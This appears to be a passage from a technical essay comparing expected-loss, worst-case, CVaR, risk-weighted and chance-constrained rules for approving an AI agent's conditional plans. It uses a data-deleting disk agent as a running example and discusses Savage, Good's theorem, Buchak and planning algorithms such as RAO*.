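This makes sense only if the losses measure how much outcomes matter, which may differ from how much money or data is at stake. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown how to derive such numbers from a person's choices between gambles. In Harsanyi's example, someone pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000. The bet loses money on average, but it makes sense if winning $1,000 matters at least a thousand times as much to that person as losing $5. Similarly, in the disk example, an overseer who assigns 100 to lost data and 1 to a full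 disk treats the certainty of a full disk as exactly as bad as a 1% chance of losing the data.

Savage went further and derived both the probabilities and the utilities from a few postulates about consistent choice. The most important postulate for conditional plans is part of what he called the sure-thing principle. If two plans have the same results when some event does not occur, the choice between them should depend only on their results when it does. Plans B and C both leave the data in place if the check would not report a backup, so the overseer should compare them only in the case where it would.

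The full worst-case rule breaks this principle. Suppose an unrelated fault will cause a loss of 100 exactly when the check would not report a backup, whichever plan the overseer approves. B and C now both have a worst-case score of 100, so the rule no longer favors C, even though nothing has changed in the one branch where the plans differ.

Many people's choices break the principle as well. The economist Maurice Allais devised an example with two decisions:

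- In the first, one can have $500,000 for certain, or a gamble with a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second, one can have an 11% chance of $500,000 or a 10% chance of $2,500,000.

Many people take the certain $500,000 in the first decision and the chance at a bigger prize in the second. No set of utilities can justify both choices. Savage admitted he had felt the same way, but then he pictured each gamble as a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets. In each decision, tickets 12 to 100 paid the same whichever gamble he chose, and on tickets 1 to 11 the two decisions were identical. He concluded that his second choice had been an error and reversed it.

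An overseer could easily have preferences like the ones Savage gave up. For example, the overseer might refuse to let the chance of losing the data rise from 0 to 0.5% for some benefit, but accept a rise from 10% to 10.5% for the same benefit. The expected-risk score treats the two increases as equally bad. Someone who values a guarantee for its own sake will not find that convincing, but Savage's lottery tickets show that such a person can't ignore whatever two plans have in common when choosing between them.

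### Good's theorem and plans that check first

Expected-utility theory also gives a general reason to favour plans that check before they act. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that free information never raises the lowest expected loss a person can attain. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds earlier versions in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson. Savage's book makes the same point.

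The proof compares two orders of choosing. Let P(s, o) be the probability that the hidden state is s and the observation is o, and let L(a, s) be the loss from action a in state s. Then

Σₒ minₐ Σₛ P(s, o) L(a, s) ≤ minₐ Σₒ Σₛ P(s, o) L(a, s)

On the left, the agent observes first and picks the best action for each observation. On the right, it has to pick one action for all of them. The left side can't be larger than the right, because an agent that has made the observation can still ignore it. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, compare this to a government that wants to maximise total income after tax. Choosing the best tax system for each US state separately works at least as well as choosing one for the whole country, since the government could choose the same system everywhere.

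Without the check, the disk agent's best choice is to leave the data, for an expected loss of 1. With the check, its best choice is to delete the data if a backup is reported, for an expected loss of 0.564, and otherwise to leave it, for a loss of 1. The average loss is then 0.887 × 0.564 + 0.113 × 1 = 0.613. The check therefore lowers the expected loss by 0.387, and an overseer who goes by the average should want it in the plan as long as running it adds less loss than that.

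In a longer example, Savage considers a shopper deciding whether to buy up to three pounds of grapes. The quality is poor with probability 1/4, fair with probability 1/2 and excellent with probability 1/4. With only that information, the best choice is to buy one pound, for an expected gain of 1. If the shopper first tastes a few grapes or asks another customer about them, the result is one of five impressions, ranked from worst to best. The best plan is then to buy 0, 1, 1, 2 or 3 pounds respectively, which raises the expected gain to about 1.26. Knowing the quality for certain would raise it to 2.

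Under the theorem, a free check can still make a disaster more likely. Without a check, the agent's best plan was C, which never loses the data. The free check made deletion worth the risk, so the best plan became B, which has a lower expected loss but loses the data once in two hundred times. An overseer who sees a check in a plan should therefore ask what the agent would have done without it.

Good's proof also has conditions, which Ahmed and Salow set out. The observation must take no money or time and lose the agent no opportunities. Making it must not change anything the outcome depends on, which rules out dropping a package to find out whether it holds a bomb. Finally, the agent must update its beliefs by Bayes' rule and then choose the action with the lowest expected loss. The variant of plan B that repeats the check until it reports a backup breaks this last condition, because the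 agent ignores every earlier result. Its checks meet the first condition, but its expected loss is 10, ten times that of plan C.

Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem can fail even for an agent that does all this. Their example is a clock with one hand and no markings, which can point in any of 60 directions. At a glance, the viewer can tell the direction only to within one step on either side. If the hand points to 53, the viewer learns that it points to 52, 53 or 54. Two of those three numbers are even, so the viewer becomes fairly confident that the number is even when it is odd. Likewise, if the number is even, the viewer becomes fairly confident that it is odd. Someone offered bets on "odd" and "even", each costing 60 cents and paying a dollar, would always pick the losing bet after looking, and would do better not to look.

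The example depends on the disputed assumption that people can receive evidence without being able to tell exactly what it is. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, also holds that the theorem is false as it stands. The traditional reply, which Wheeler calls lore, is that every supposed exception involves some hidden disadvantage of learning. None of this affects the disk agent, which has the exact result of its check. But an overseer can use Ahmed and Salow's revised advice, which is to make one's action depend on the answer to a question, and treat a check as worth including in a plan when its result determines what the agent does next.

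### Can a large enough loss do all the work?

Someone who dislikes plan B's 1-in-200 chance of disaster can still use the average. If losing the data is worse than a loss of 100 suggests, the overseer should assign it a larger loss. If that loss is above about 177, plan C has the lower expected loss. On this view the worst-case rule is unnecessary, because anyone horrified by an outcome will assign it a loss large enough for the average to rule out most plans that risk it.

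Majumdar and Pavone raise a common complaint about averages when they ask whether a passenger in an autonomous car would be happy to hear that its average behaviour is not to crash. An expected-risk score answers this complaint if it includes a realistic loss for a crash, because it then gives the passenger more protection than that assurance does. However, the loss is hard to choose. Majumdar and Pavone warn that adjusting costs until the robot seems cautious enough can become "cost function hacking" and lead to irrational behaviour. Under expected-utility theory, the loss has to reflect a trade-off that the overseer would accept everywhere, not just in the plan under review.

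Suppose the overseer raises the loss for lost data to a million. Plan B is then acceptable only if the probability of disaster is below about 0.9 in a million. That position is consistent, but it makes the decision depend on a probability too small to measure with any ordinary test of the check. If the overseer can say only that the probability is between one in a hundred million and one in a hundred thousand, the expected loss from disaster could be anywhere from 0.01 to 10, compared with a loss of 1 for a full disk.

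Assigning disaster an infinite loss doesn't help, because every plan with any chance of disaster would then have an infinite expected loss. A and B would tie, as they do under the full worst case. If a full disk had one chance in a billion of corrupting the data, C would tie with them too.

Wald mentioned another way to handle errors of very different kinds, such as those that kill people and those that lose money. The experimenter can set an upper limit on the probability of the more serious error and choose among the procedures that stay within it. Such limits fall between the worst-case and average rules, as do scores such as CVaR, which average only the worst few percent of cases.

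### When the worst case is a defensible guide

By 1971, when he wrote the preface to his second edition, Savage counted minimax rules among the "ill-founded" devices of statistics. But he had described circumstances in which he might use one. Suppose the minimax choice risks only a small loss, in his sense of avoidable loss, while the alternatives risk a large one in situations that are not close to incredible. If a friend recommended one of those alternatives because of long experience or a broker's tip, Savage could answer that he respected the advice but knew for certain the most he could lose by ignoring it. He thought he might give this answer even if his own rough probabilities favoured the friend's choice, since he might not trust those probabilities enough to act on them.

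This answer works only if there is a safe plan with a small downside. Plan C is one, because its score can never exceed 1. If every available plan could lose the data, all of them would have a worst-case score of 100, and the overseer would have to compare probabilities. If the safe plan had a large downside, the overseer would be in the same position as Harsanyi's traveller, who is stuck in the dull job in New York.

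The argument is also stronger when the loss has no clear upper limit or can't be reversed. An overseer who approves a thousand separate plans like B can expect about five lost data sets and a total loss of about 613, compared with 1,000 for a thousand plans like C. The savings on the other plans make up for the five disasters. But if the first disaster would end everything that follows, there may be no later savings to offset it. A defender of the average would include that in the loss, but would then have to put a number on it.

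Harsanyi accepts that maximin sometimes gives sensible results, but only where its choices have the highest expected utility available, or close to it. An overseer who can compute expected utility therefore doesn't need the rule, but it can still be useful to one who can't, which is why Wald's condition matters most. If the figures for the disk are reliable, the case for C is weak, because it gives up 0.387 on average for a guarantee that the stated losses don't justify. If the 5% rate of false reports is a guess, or someone could tamper with the check, the overseer has no reliable average to use. Approving C then limits the loss to 1, the loss from a full disk, however reliable the check is.

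## Which rules lie between the worst case and the average?

A 1-in-200 chance of losing the data determines plan B's worst-case score but adds only 0.5 to its average loss. Several rules from finance and robotics fall between these two scores. Some use only the worst executions, up to a chosen fraction of the total, and others limit the probability of a stated harm. *Risk-Aware Robotics* (Akella, Dixit and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the need for them with a robot that searches rubble for survivors. A worst-case planner may find no acceptable route, while one that uses the average may take a route that ends the mission.

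### Value-at-risk, CVaR and chance constraints

A plan's value-at-risk at level α is the smallest loss that the plan exceeds with probability at most α. If Z is the loss,

VaR_α(Z) = min{z : P(Z > z) ≤ α}

With α = 5%, Plan A's value-at-risk is 100, because its loss is above 0 in 10% of cases, more than the 5% allowed. Plan B's loss is above 0 in 11.8% of cases but above 1 in only 0.5%, so its value-at-risk is 1. Plan C's is also 1, so the rule gives B and C the same score. Because B loses the data in fewer than 5% of cases, it would still score 1 if losing the data carried a loss of a billion.

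Conditional value-at-risk, or CVaR, averages the losses in the worst fraction α of cases:

CVaR_α(Z) = (1/α) ∫₀^α VaR_τ(Z) dτ

The worst 5% of plan B's cases are the 0.5% in which the agent loses the data and another 4.5% in which the disk stays full. Plan B's CVaR is therefore (0.005 × 100 + 0.045 × 1) ÷ 0.05 = 10.9. Plan A's CVaR is 100 and plan C's is 1.

Akella and colleagues, like many writers, also describe CVaR as the average loss in cases where the loss is at least the value-at-risk. The two definitions agree when losses vary smoothly, but plan B's losses come in steps. Its loss is 1 or more in 11.8% of cases, and the average over those cases is 5.2, less than half the correct figure. A formula that Akella and colleagues give as the formal definition avoids the problem:

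CVaR_α(Z) = min over z of { z + E[max(0, Z − z)] ÷ α }

The variable z can be read as a reserve set aside in advance, with any loss beyond it multiplied by 1/α, which is 20 when α is 5%. The best reserve for plan B is 1, which again gives 1 + 20 × 0.005 × 99 = 10.9.

A chance constraint limits the probability of a stated harm. If the limit is 1% for deleting data that has no backup, plan A fails at 10%, while plans B and C pass at 0.5% and 0%. These probabilities are for the whole plan before it runs; a limit on each branch would be a different rule. The overseer needs another rule to choose between B and C. If that rule is the lowest average loss, the overseer approves B.

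The chance constraint P(Z > t) ≤ α is the same condition as the value-at-risk limit VaR_α(Z) ≤ t, and neither takes account of how far the loss goes past the threshold. For this reason, Majumdar and Pavone consider chance constraints suitable for harms that either happen or don't, such as a collision, but unsuitable where the size of the harm varies. The disk agent either loses the data or doesn't, so a chance constraint suits it. If an agent might delete either one folder or a company's whole archive, a limit on the probability of "any deletion without a backup" would count both as the same event.

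A limit on CVaR covers a chance constraint as well, since CVaR is never smaller than value-at-risk. If CVaR at 5% is at most t, the loss exceeds t in at most 5% of cases. Akella and colleagues also describe a stricter measure, entropic value-at-risk, which weights large losses exponentially and is never smaller than CVaR:

EVaR_α(Z) = inf over z > 0 of { (1/z) ln( E[e^(zZ)] ÷ α ) }

The disk plans score as follows, with α = 5% wherever a rule needs a level:

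| Rule | Plan A | Plan B | Plan C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 10 | 0.613 | 1 |
| Value-at-risk | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR | 100 | 10.9 | 1 |
| Entropic value-at-risk | 100 | 68.3 | 1 |
| Worst case | 100 | 100 | 1 |

CVaR gives the three plans different scores, but it ranks B ahead of C only if the chosen fraction, α, is above 61.3%. Plan B's CVaR is 100 for any fraction up to 0.5%, 50.5 at 1%, 5.95 at 10% and 1.23 at 50%. Above 11.8%, the fraction includes every case in which B causes a loss, so B's score is 0.613 ÷ α. An overseer who picks 1%, 5% or 10% will therefore reject B in favour of C, as the worst-case rule does.

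A better check would not change this. Even with a perfect check, the disk would stay full in the 10% of cases where no backup exists, so plan B's CVaR at 5% would be 1 and would only tie with C's. Plan B's advantage comes from the cases where it frees the disk, which CVaR at 5% leaves out.

### Six axioms for a risk score

Majumdar and Pavone imagine a Robot Certification Agency that requires a robot's owner to deposit money before the robot operates, in case it causes damage. The robot's cost Z is an uncertain amount of money, and its risk ρ(Z) is the size of the deposit. An agency that goes by the average would ask for the expected cost, and a very cautious one would ask for the largest possible cost. Majumdar and Pavone propose six axioms that any sensible ρ should satisfy, adapted from work in finance. The right-hand column applies each one to an agent's plan.

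| Axiom | Condition | For an agent's plan |
|---|---|---|
| Monotonicity | If Z ≤ Z′ in every outcome, then ρ(Z) ≤ ρ(Z′) | A plan that never does worse than another can't have a higher score |
| Translation invariance | ρ(Z + c) = ρ(Z) + c | A fixed loss in every execution raises the score by the same amount |
| Positive homogeneity | ρ(βZ) = βρ(Z) for β ≥ 0 | Doubling every loss doubles the score |
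| Subadditivity | ρ(Z + Z′) ≤ ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two plans together score no more than the sum of their separate scores |
| Comonotone additivity | If Z and Z′ rise and fall together, ρ(Z + Z′) = ρ(Z) + ρ(Z′) | Two plans that go wrong in the same circumstances don't offset each other |
| Law invariance | If Z and Z′ have the same distribution, ρ(Z) = ρ(Z′) | Only the losses and their probabilities count, whichever branch they fall in |

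Subadditivity and comonotone additivity concern plans that run side by side. Suppose two agents follow plan A on two separate data sets, each with a 10% chance of having no backup. Each run alone has a CVaR of 100 at 5%. If both data sets rely on the same backup server, the agents lose both or neither, and the pair has a CVaR of 200. If the backups are independent, the agents lose both data sets in only 1% of cases and exactly one in 18%, so the loss in the worst 5% of cases averages 120.

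The average, the worst case and CVaR satisfy all six axioms, but value-at-risk fails subadditivity. Suppose eleven agents each follow plan B on their own data, with independent backups and checks. Each plan has a value-at-risk of 1 at the 5% level, so the separate scores add up to 11. But the chance that at least one agent loses its data is 1 − 0.995¹¹, or about 5.4%, so the value-at-risk of all eleven together is at least 100. An overseer who used this rule could reject one large job and then approve it piece by piece. With CVaR, the score for the whole job is never higher than the sum of the separate scores.

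Majumdar and Pavone give a more extreme example of how value-at-risk goes wrong. One plan has possible costs of 1, 2 and 3, with probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The other has possible costs of 1, 1.99 and ten billion, with the same probabilities. At a level of 30%, value-at-risk is 2 for the first plan and 1.99 for the second, so the rule favours the second plan despite its one in five chance of costing ten billion. In 2014 the Basel Committee, which sets standards for bank supervision, replaced value-at-risk with CVaR in its guidelines on market risk.

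Another popular score in robotics is the mean plus some multiple of the variance. It can break monotonicity, because it penalises variation even when it comes from unusually good results. In Majumdar and Pavone's example, one controller has costs of 1, 2, 3 and 4 in four equally likely situations, and another has costs of 2, 2, 3 and 4 in the same situations. The first is never worse and sometimes better, but its mean plus variance is 3.75, against 3.4375 for the other, so the worse controller gets the better score. Majumdar and Pavone write that this score satisfies only law invariance, but it also satisfies translation invariance, since adding a fixed cost to every outcome raises the mean by that amount and doesn't change the variance.

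Some of the axioms are more questionable than others. Majumdar and Pavone themselves doubt whether subadditivity and comonotone additivity apply to low-level control. A humanoid robot might have one penalty for leaning and another for looking away from its target. It can't do the two tasks separately, so it is unclear what the sum of their separate risks would mean. They think positive homogeneity should hold in any robotics application, because scaling the losses only changes their units. That is true of a switch from dollars to cents, but a company that could survive losing one million dollars and not ten million might reasonably want more than ten times the deposit for the larger loss. The axiom is easier to accept when the losses already measure how much each outcome matters, as they do in the disk example.

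### Mixtures of CVaRs

The scores that satisfy all six axioms are called distortion risk metrics. A theorem that Majumdar and Pavone take from the finance literature shows that each of them is a weighted average of CVaRs at different levels:

ρ(Z) = ∫ CVaR_α(Z) ν(dα)

where the weights ν add up to 1. All the weight at α = 1 gives the ordinary average, and all of it at α = 0 gives the worst case. An overseer might want a score that is mostly the average with some extra attention to the worst 5%. If CVaR at 5% gets a weight of w and the average gets the rest, plan B scores 0.613 + 10.287w. This is below plan C's score of 1 only if w is less than about 3.8%, so even a small weight on the worst cases is enough to reject B.

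The first four axioms alone define a larger class, the coherent risk metrics. Each metric in this class equals the highest average loss over some set of probability distributions. For CVaR at 5%, the set contains every distribution that makes no outcome more than 20 times as probable as the model does. For plan B, the worst such distribution raises the probability of losing the data from 0.5% to 10% and assigns the other 90% to a loss of 1, so the average is again 10.9. An overseer who uses this CVaR is in effect asking how plan B would do on average if losing the data were 20 times as likely as the model implies.

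The axioms do not determine the weights. Majumdar and Pavone suggest learning them from people, by finding the metric that best explains how humans judge risk in a given setting and having the robot use it. This would make the robot's caution predictable, but the robot would also copy any mistakes people make about rare events.

### Is it rational to give bad outcomes extra weight?

A certification agency may have practical reasons for caution, but the case for the average was that a rational person minimises expected loss, once the losses measure what matters. The philosopher Lara Buchak disputes this in her book *Risk and Rationality*. As Buchak (2017), in *Precis of Risk and Rationality*, summarises it, expected-utility theory takes account of how good each outcome is and how probable it is, and leaves out a third thing, the person's attitude to risk. Her alternative is risk-weighted expected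 utility. With outcomes ordered from worst to best,

REU = u₁ + Σᵢ r(pᵢ) × (uᵢ − uᵢ₋₁), for i = 2, …, n

Here uᵢ is the utility of outcome i, pᵢ is the probability of doing at least that well, and r is the person's risk function, which runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1. The formula starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by r(pᵢ). If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r is convex, as p² is, uncertain improvements get less weight than their probability, and Buchak calls the person risk-avoidant.

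Her example is a choice between a stable job with utility 4 and a start-up. The start-up fails with probability 0.2 (utility 1), does moderately well with probability 0.5 (utility 4), very well with probability 0.29 (utility 6) and amazingly well with probability 0.01 (utility 7). Its expected utility is 4.01, slightly more than the stable job's. With r(p) = p², the start-up's value is 1 + 0.8² × 3 + 0.3² × 2 + 0.01² × 1 = 3.10, which makes the stable job clearly better.

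For the disk plans, count each loss as a negative utility and again use r(p) = p². Plan B's value is −100 + 0.995² × 99 + 0.882² × 1, or about −1.21. Plan C's is −1 and plan A's is −19. An overseer with this risk function approves C, while one who uses the average approves B. The calculation is a distortion metric in another form, because every convex risk function corresponds to a mixture of CVaRs. For p², the mixture weights each level α by 2α, so most of the weight falls on large fractions.

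CVaR alone violates one of Buchak's requirements. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran, 2026) explains that Buchak requires a strictly increasing risk function because she holds that an improvement in any possible outcome must count for something. The risk function for CVaR at 5% is zero for every probability up to 95%, so improvements in the best 95% of cases don't affect the score. For example, a faulty version of plan B might delete the same data in the same circumstances but never free any space. Its loss is 100 with probability 0.005 and otherwise 1. Its CVaR at 5% is 10.9, the same as plan B's, although plan B is better in 88% of cases and never worse. Monotonicity allows such ties, but an overseer can avoid them by mixing a little of the average into the score.

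Easwaran also extends the theory by allowing infinite weight on the worst outcomes. Such a rule ranks plans by their worst case and uses the other outcomes to break ties. It would rank C first and then put B ahead of A, whereas the plain worst-case rule leaves A and B tied.

Buchak's case for calling these attitudes rational starts from examples. Her Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, compares two coffee drinkers who would both rather have one cup for certain than a coin flip between none and two. One can't tolerate a second cup. The other enjoys each cup equally but won't give up a guaranteed cup unless the possible gain is large. Expected-utility theory can explain both choices only if the second cup is worth less than the first, which is false for the second drinker.

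Her theory also allows the choices in Allais's example, which Savage decided were a mistake. Suppose winning nothing has utility 0, $500,000 has utility 1 and $2,500,000 has utility H. With r(p) = p², the certain $500,000 beats the first gamble if 0.99² + 0.1² × (H − 1) is less than 1, so H must be below 2.99. The 10% chance of the larger prize beats the 11% chance of the smaller one if 0.1² × H is more than 0.11², so H must be above 1.21. Any H between 1.21 and 2.99 therefore fits both choices. Expected utility rules out making both, because H would have to be both below and above 1.1.

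The philosopher Richard Pettigrew accepts Buchak's account of which preferences are rational, but in *Buchak on risk and rationality II* (2014) he objects to her account of how people should arrive at them. His main argument is that someone who departs from expected utility has preferences that don't match the best estimates of what each option is worth. Buchak illustrates this in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality* with a fair coin. A bet on heads pays 100 if the coin lands heads and nothing otherwise, a bet on tails does the reverse, and not betting pays 50. Expected utility values all three options at 50. A person with r(p) = p² values each bet at 25 and not betting at 50. However the coin lands, one bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0. The risk-avoidant values are therefore less accurate either way, with squared errors that add up to 6,250, compared with 5,000 for the expected-utility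 values.

Buchak replies that a risk-avoidant person doesn't regard all errors as equally serious, because being right about how bad things could get matters more to them. Adding up squared errors assumes that all errors count alike, which is the point in dispute. She also argues that decision theory should rank options, and that the value it gives an option is not a forecast of what will happen. She concedes that her theory has a drawback here, because it can't describe people as trying to estimate accurately what their options are worth.

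An overseer can largely accept her reply when approving a single plan, because that decision needs only a ranking. The objection is stronger when the scores are used for something else, such as budgeting for losses. A thousand independent plans like B will lose a total of about 613, so an overseer who set aside 1,210 based on the risk-weighted score would reserve almost twice the expected loss. The overseer should therefore report the average separately, even when using another rule to decide.

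Pettigrew also argues that expected utility can reproduce Buchak's preferences if outcomes include the option that led to them (*Buchak on risk and rationality III*, 2014). In the disk example, a full disk would have a loss of 1 under plan C but about 1.88 under plan B, where lost data would have a loss of 199.5. The weighted average for plan B is then 1.21, as before. Buchak accepts the arithmetic but objects that the new numbers don't represent anything recognisable. In Pettigrew's own example, outcomes with utilities of 3, 5, 5 and 6 get new values of 5.1, 5.5, 5.5 and 2.4, so the best outcome now has the lowest value. Moving the zero point of the original scale, which should make no difference, changes the order again.

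One drawback of the theory that Briggs (2015) lists in *Risk and Rationality*, a review of the book, is a more practical problem for anyone who has to score branching plans. Under expected utility, each part of a gamble has its own value, and the value of the whole is the weighted average of those values. Under Buchak's theory, what a part contributes depends on the rest of the gamble. An overseer who uses her rule, or CVaR, therefore can't score each branch separately and then average the results. For example, under r(p) = p², Plan B's two branches score about 1.12 and 1, and no weighted average of those can reach the whole plan's score of 1.21.

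### Choosing a chain of agents

Value-at-risk is easier to compute for a long task than many other scores. *Risk-Sensitive Agent Compositions* (Shabadi and Alur, 2025) uses it to choose between chains of AI agents. The paper represents a task as a graph without loops, where each edge is an agent that carries out one subtask and each path from start to finish is a sequence of agents that could complete the task. In one example, a drone can fly from its starting room to its target through either of two rooms, with a separate agent for each stage. In another, the task is to plot a country's literacy rates over five decades, using data from either UNESCO or the World Bank.

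The loss for a path is the largest loss of any agent along it. For the drone, an agent's loss is the negative of its closest distance to an obstacle, so a near miss gives a high loss. Most earlier work adds up the losses from each step, which makes sense for quantities such as fuel use. Shabadi and Alur argue that the maximum is better for violations of safety, fairness or privacy. Flying well clear of the walls in one room doesn't make up for nearly hitting one in the next.

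The aim is to find the path with the lowest value-at-risk at some level α, which they call the risk budget. Testing every path would work, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the graph. Their algorithm, BucketedVaR, avoids this by dividing the budget between the steps. Suppose the budget is 5% and a path has two agents. If the first agent's loss exceeds q in 4% of cases and the second's does so in 1%, then at least one of them exceeds q in at most 5% of cases. This is the union bound: the probability that at least one of several events happens is no more than the sum of their probabilities. In general, if the shares αᵢ add up to α,

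VaR_α(max(R₁, …, R_m)) ≤ maxᵢ VaR_αᵢ(Rᵢ)

where Rᵢ is the loss of agent i. A larger share lowers the estimate for that agent, so the algorithm gives more of the budget to the agents with larger losses.

BucketedVaR uses dynamic programming to find a good division of the budget, building the solution to a large problem from stored solutions to smaller ones. It cuts the budget into d equal pieces and works through the graph from the start. At each point, and for each amount of budget spent so far, it stores the best partial path, the estimated value-at-risk, and a sample of the situations in which that path leaves the next agent. To extend a path, it runs the next agent from those situations, tries each possible share of the budget, and takes the larger of the old estimate and the new agent's. The running time is proportional to n(d + 1)²|V|², where n is the number of samples and |V| is the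 number of points in the graph. Averaging the estimates for the budgets α/d, 2α/d, ..., α also gives an approximate CVaR.

The union bound holds whether or not the agents' losses are independent, so dependence can make the estimate too high but not too low. Shabadi and Alur prove that the excess is small when the losses are independent. With unlimited samples and pieces, the estimate is then at most the 1 − α + α²/2 quantile of the loss on the best path. For a 10% budget, that is the 90.5% quantile, where the exact answer would be the 90% quantile.

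With a limited number of samples, their guarantee is much weaker. It allows the estimate to fall short by an additional probability of

γ = |V| √( ln(2(d + 1)²|V|²/δ) ÷ 2n )

with confidence 1 − δ. One of their test problems has 13 points in its graph, and they used 10,000 samples and 100 pieces. At 95% confidence γ is about 0.39, almost four times a risk budget of 10%. It would take roughly 15 million samples to bring it down to 0.01. The evidence that the method works at practical sample sizes therefore comes from the experiments.

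Shabadi and Alur ran four simulated tasks with agents trained by reinforcement learning. DroneNav is the drone example, and 16-Rooms has 16 possible paths of eight agents each through a grid of rooms. In Fetch a robot arm picks up and moves an object, and in BoxRelay a player with limited battery power carries boxes between rooms. They compared the algorithm with a baseline that sampled every path, then checked the estimates against 10,000 fresh samples. The results for a 10% budget were:

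| Task | Estimate from BucketedVaR | Estimate from testing every path | Fresh losses below the BucketedVaR estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DroneNav | −0.330 | −0.330 | 89.8% |
| 16-Rooms | −0.0135 | −0.0135 | 91.2% |
| Fetch | 0.348 | 0.339 | 90.9% |
| BoxRelay | 176 steps | 175 steps | 90.9% |

An exact estimate would give 90% in the last column. BucketedVaR chose the same path as the baseline in every task. In 16-Rooms it gave one agent 2.3 percentage points of the 10% budget and another agent none. In DroneNav, both routes reach the target with probability 1, so a method that only maximises success would rate them equally. BucketedVaR picked the route with smaller obstacles. The estimates also stayed close when Shabadi and Alur simulated paths of up to 40 agents by repeating the eight from 16-Rooms with independent draws.

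Shabadi and Alur tested dependence separately, on artificial losses that shared a random component whose strength they could set. The estimates remained reasonable up to a setting of 0.5 and broke down at 1, where all the losses were identical. The correlation between two agents' losses in this test is the square of the setting, so 0.5 means a correlation of only 0.25. Real agents could easily exceed that, for example if several use the same language model and misread the same instruction. Shabadi and Alur argue that independence holds when losses measure behaviour and don't directly affect success at the task, but an agent that starts from a bad position left by the previous one may well behave worse. They also acknowledge that language-model agents may have no well-defined loss, so the scores would have to come from human ratings or another model's judgement, which can be expensive and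 unreliable.

The method needs changes before it can score a conditional plan. In an agent graph, the planner chooses the path and can avoid a dangerous route. In a conditional plan, the agent's observations determine the path. An overseer who finds a dangerous branch can't prevent the observation that leads to it, and can only reject the plan or ask for a different action in that branch. Risks also combine differently. Two successive steps that each carry a 1% risk of harm can together carry a risk of up to 2%, but two alternative branches that each carry a 1% risk give the whole plan a risk of 1%, since only one of them will run.

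## Should a risk limit bind the whole plan or every branch?

Suppose the disk agent gets a better check, whose answer is always right when it finishes. But the check times out with probability 0.01, mostly when the backup server is having problems, and after a timeout there is only a 50% chance that a backup exists. Under plan D, the agent follows the check's answer if it gets one, and deletes the data anyway after a timeout.

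Whole-plan risk is the average over all branches before the agent has observed anything. For plan D, it is 0.01 × 0.5, or a 0.5% chance of losing the data. Branch risk is the risk once the agent is on a particular branch. For plan D, it is 50% after a timeout and zero otherwise. Plan B has the same whole-plan risk, but its branch risk never exceeds 0.56%. Both plans therefore meet a 1% limit on the whole plan, but only plan B meets a 1% limit on every branch.

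Scores that depend only on losses and their probabilities don't reflect this difference. Plan D's average loss is 0.595, slightly better than plan B's 0.613, and both plans have a CVaR of 10.9 at 5%. If an overseer approves a thousand independent plans of either kind, the agents will lose about five data sets. Under plan B, nothing distinguishes those five from the rest of the 887 deletions, whereas under plan D they all fall among ten timeouts. Not deleting the data in those ten cases would save all five data sets and leave ten disks full, cutting the average loss per plan from 0.595 to 0.105.

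A planner that minimised the average loss would make this change itself. But many planners maximise one quantity subject to a limit on another. Suppose a planner must free the disk as often as possible while keeping the chance of losing data at or below 1%. Plan D frees the disk in 90.5% of cases and the safer version frees it in 89.5%, so the planner chooses D.

### Chance-constrained planning

A chance-constrained POMDP is a planning problem of this kind. The planner looks for the highest expected reward among plans whose probability of harm stays within a limit Δ. Santana, Thiébaux and Williams (2016), in *RAO*, derived the relevant probability, which they call execution risk, for agents that cannot see the true state. It is the chance of harm from a given point onwards. For a belief state b,

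er(b) = r(b) + (1 − r(b)) × Σₒ P(o) er(bₒ)

r(b) is the probability that the agent is already in a harmful state, P(o) is the probability of observation o if it is not, and bₒ is the belief state after o. For plan D, the sum at the start is 0.99 × 0 + 0.01 × 0.5.

The simplest approach applies the limit only to the execution risk at the start. In *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning*, Zhitnikov and Indelman (2023) object that this averages over executions without regard to the observations that led to them. The observations affect the result only by determining the agent's actions.

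The RAO* algorithm also looks at later belief states. It searches forward through a tree of actions and observations, and uses a rough estimate of the remaining risk to cut off branches that are too dangerous. The estimate must never be too high, or the algorithm could discard an acceptable plan. Zhitnikov and Indelman write that, to their knowledge, nobody has settled how strict the later limits should be. If the same 1% limit applied everywhere, plan D would fail, since its risk after a timeout is 50%.

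RAO*'s pruning test, as Zhitnikov and Indelman restate it, works out a different limit for each branch. It takes what remains of the allowance, subtracts the risk in the other branches, and divides by the branch's own probability:

r(bᵢ) ≤ [ (Δ − r(b)) ÷ (1 − r(b)) − Σⱼ≠ᵢ P(oⱼ) r(bⱼ) ] ÷ P(oᵢ)

With Δ at 1%, plan D's timeout branch gets an allowance of 0.01 ÷ 0.01, or 100%, so the test can't remove it. With Δ at 0.4%, the allowance would be 40%, and the branch would fail the test. The limit still applies to the whole plan, so a rarer branch is allowed more risk. Zhitnikov and Indelman also note that passing the test does not prove that a plan meets the limit, so the planner has to check the surviving plans again.

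Stopping the search early can also make a plan look safer than it is. *Expectation Optimization with Probabilistic Guarantees in POMDPs with Discounted-sum Objectives* (Chatterjee, Elgyütt and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a risk limit of 2/3. RAO* stops before exploring one of the states that its preferred action can lead to, and a short-sighted estimate counts the risk from that state as zero. The plan appears to have a risk of 1/4, but every deterministic plan that includes the action has a risk of 3/4. The error comes from trusting an unfinished search, since the estimate is meant to be too low until the search is complete.

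Chatterjee and colleagues' own algorithm, RAMCP, errs in the other direction. It starts with an estimated failure risk of 100% and lowers the estimate only as it finds executions that reach the required payoff. If time runs out, the estimate may be too high but not too low. After each observation, RAMCP sets the branch's new limit to the share of risk that the plan had assigned to that branch. For plan D, the limit after a timeout would be 50%.

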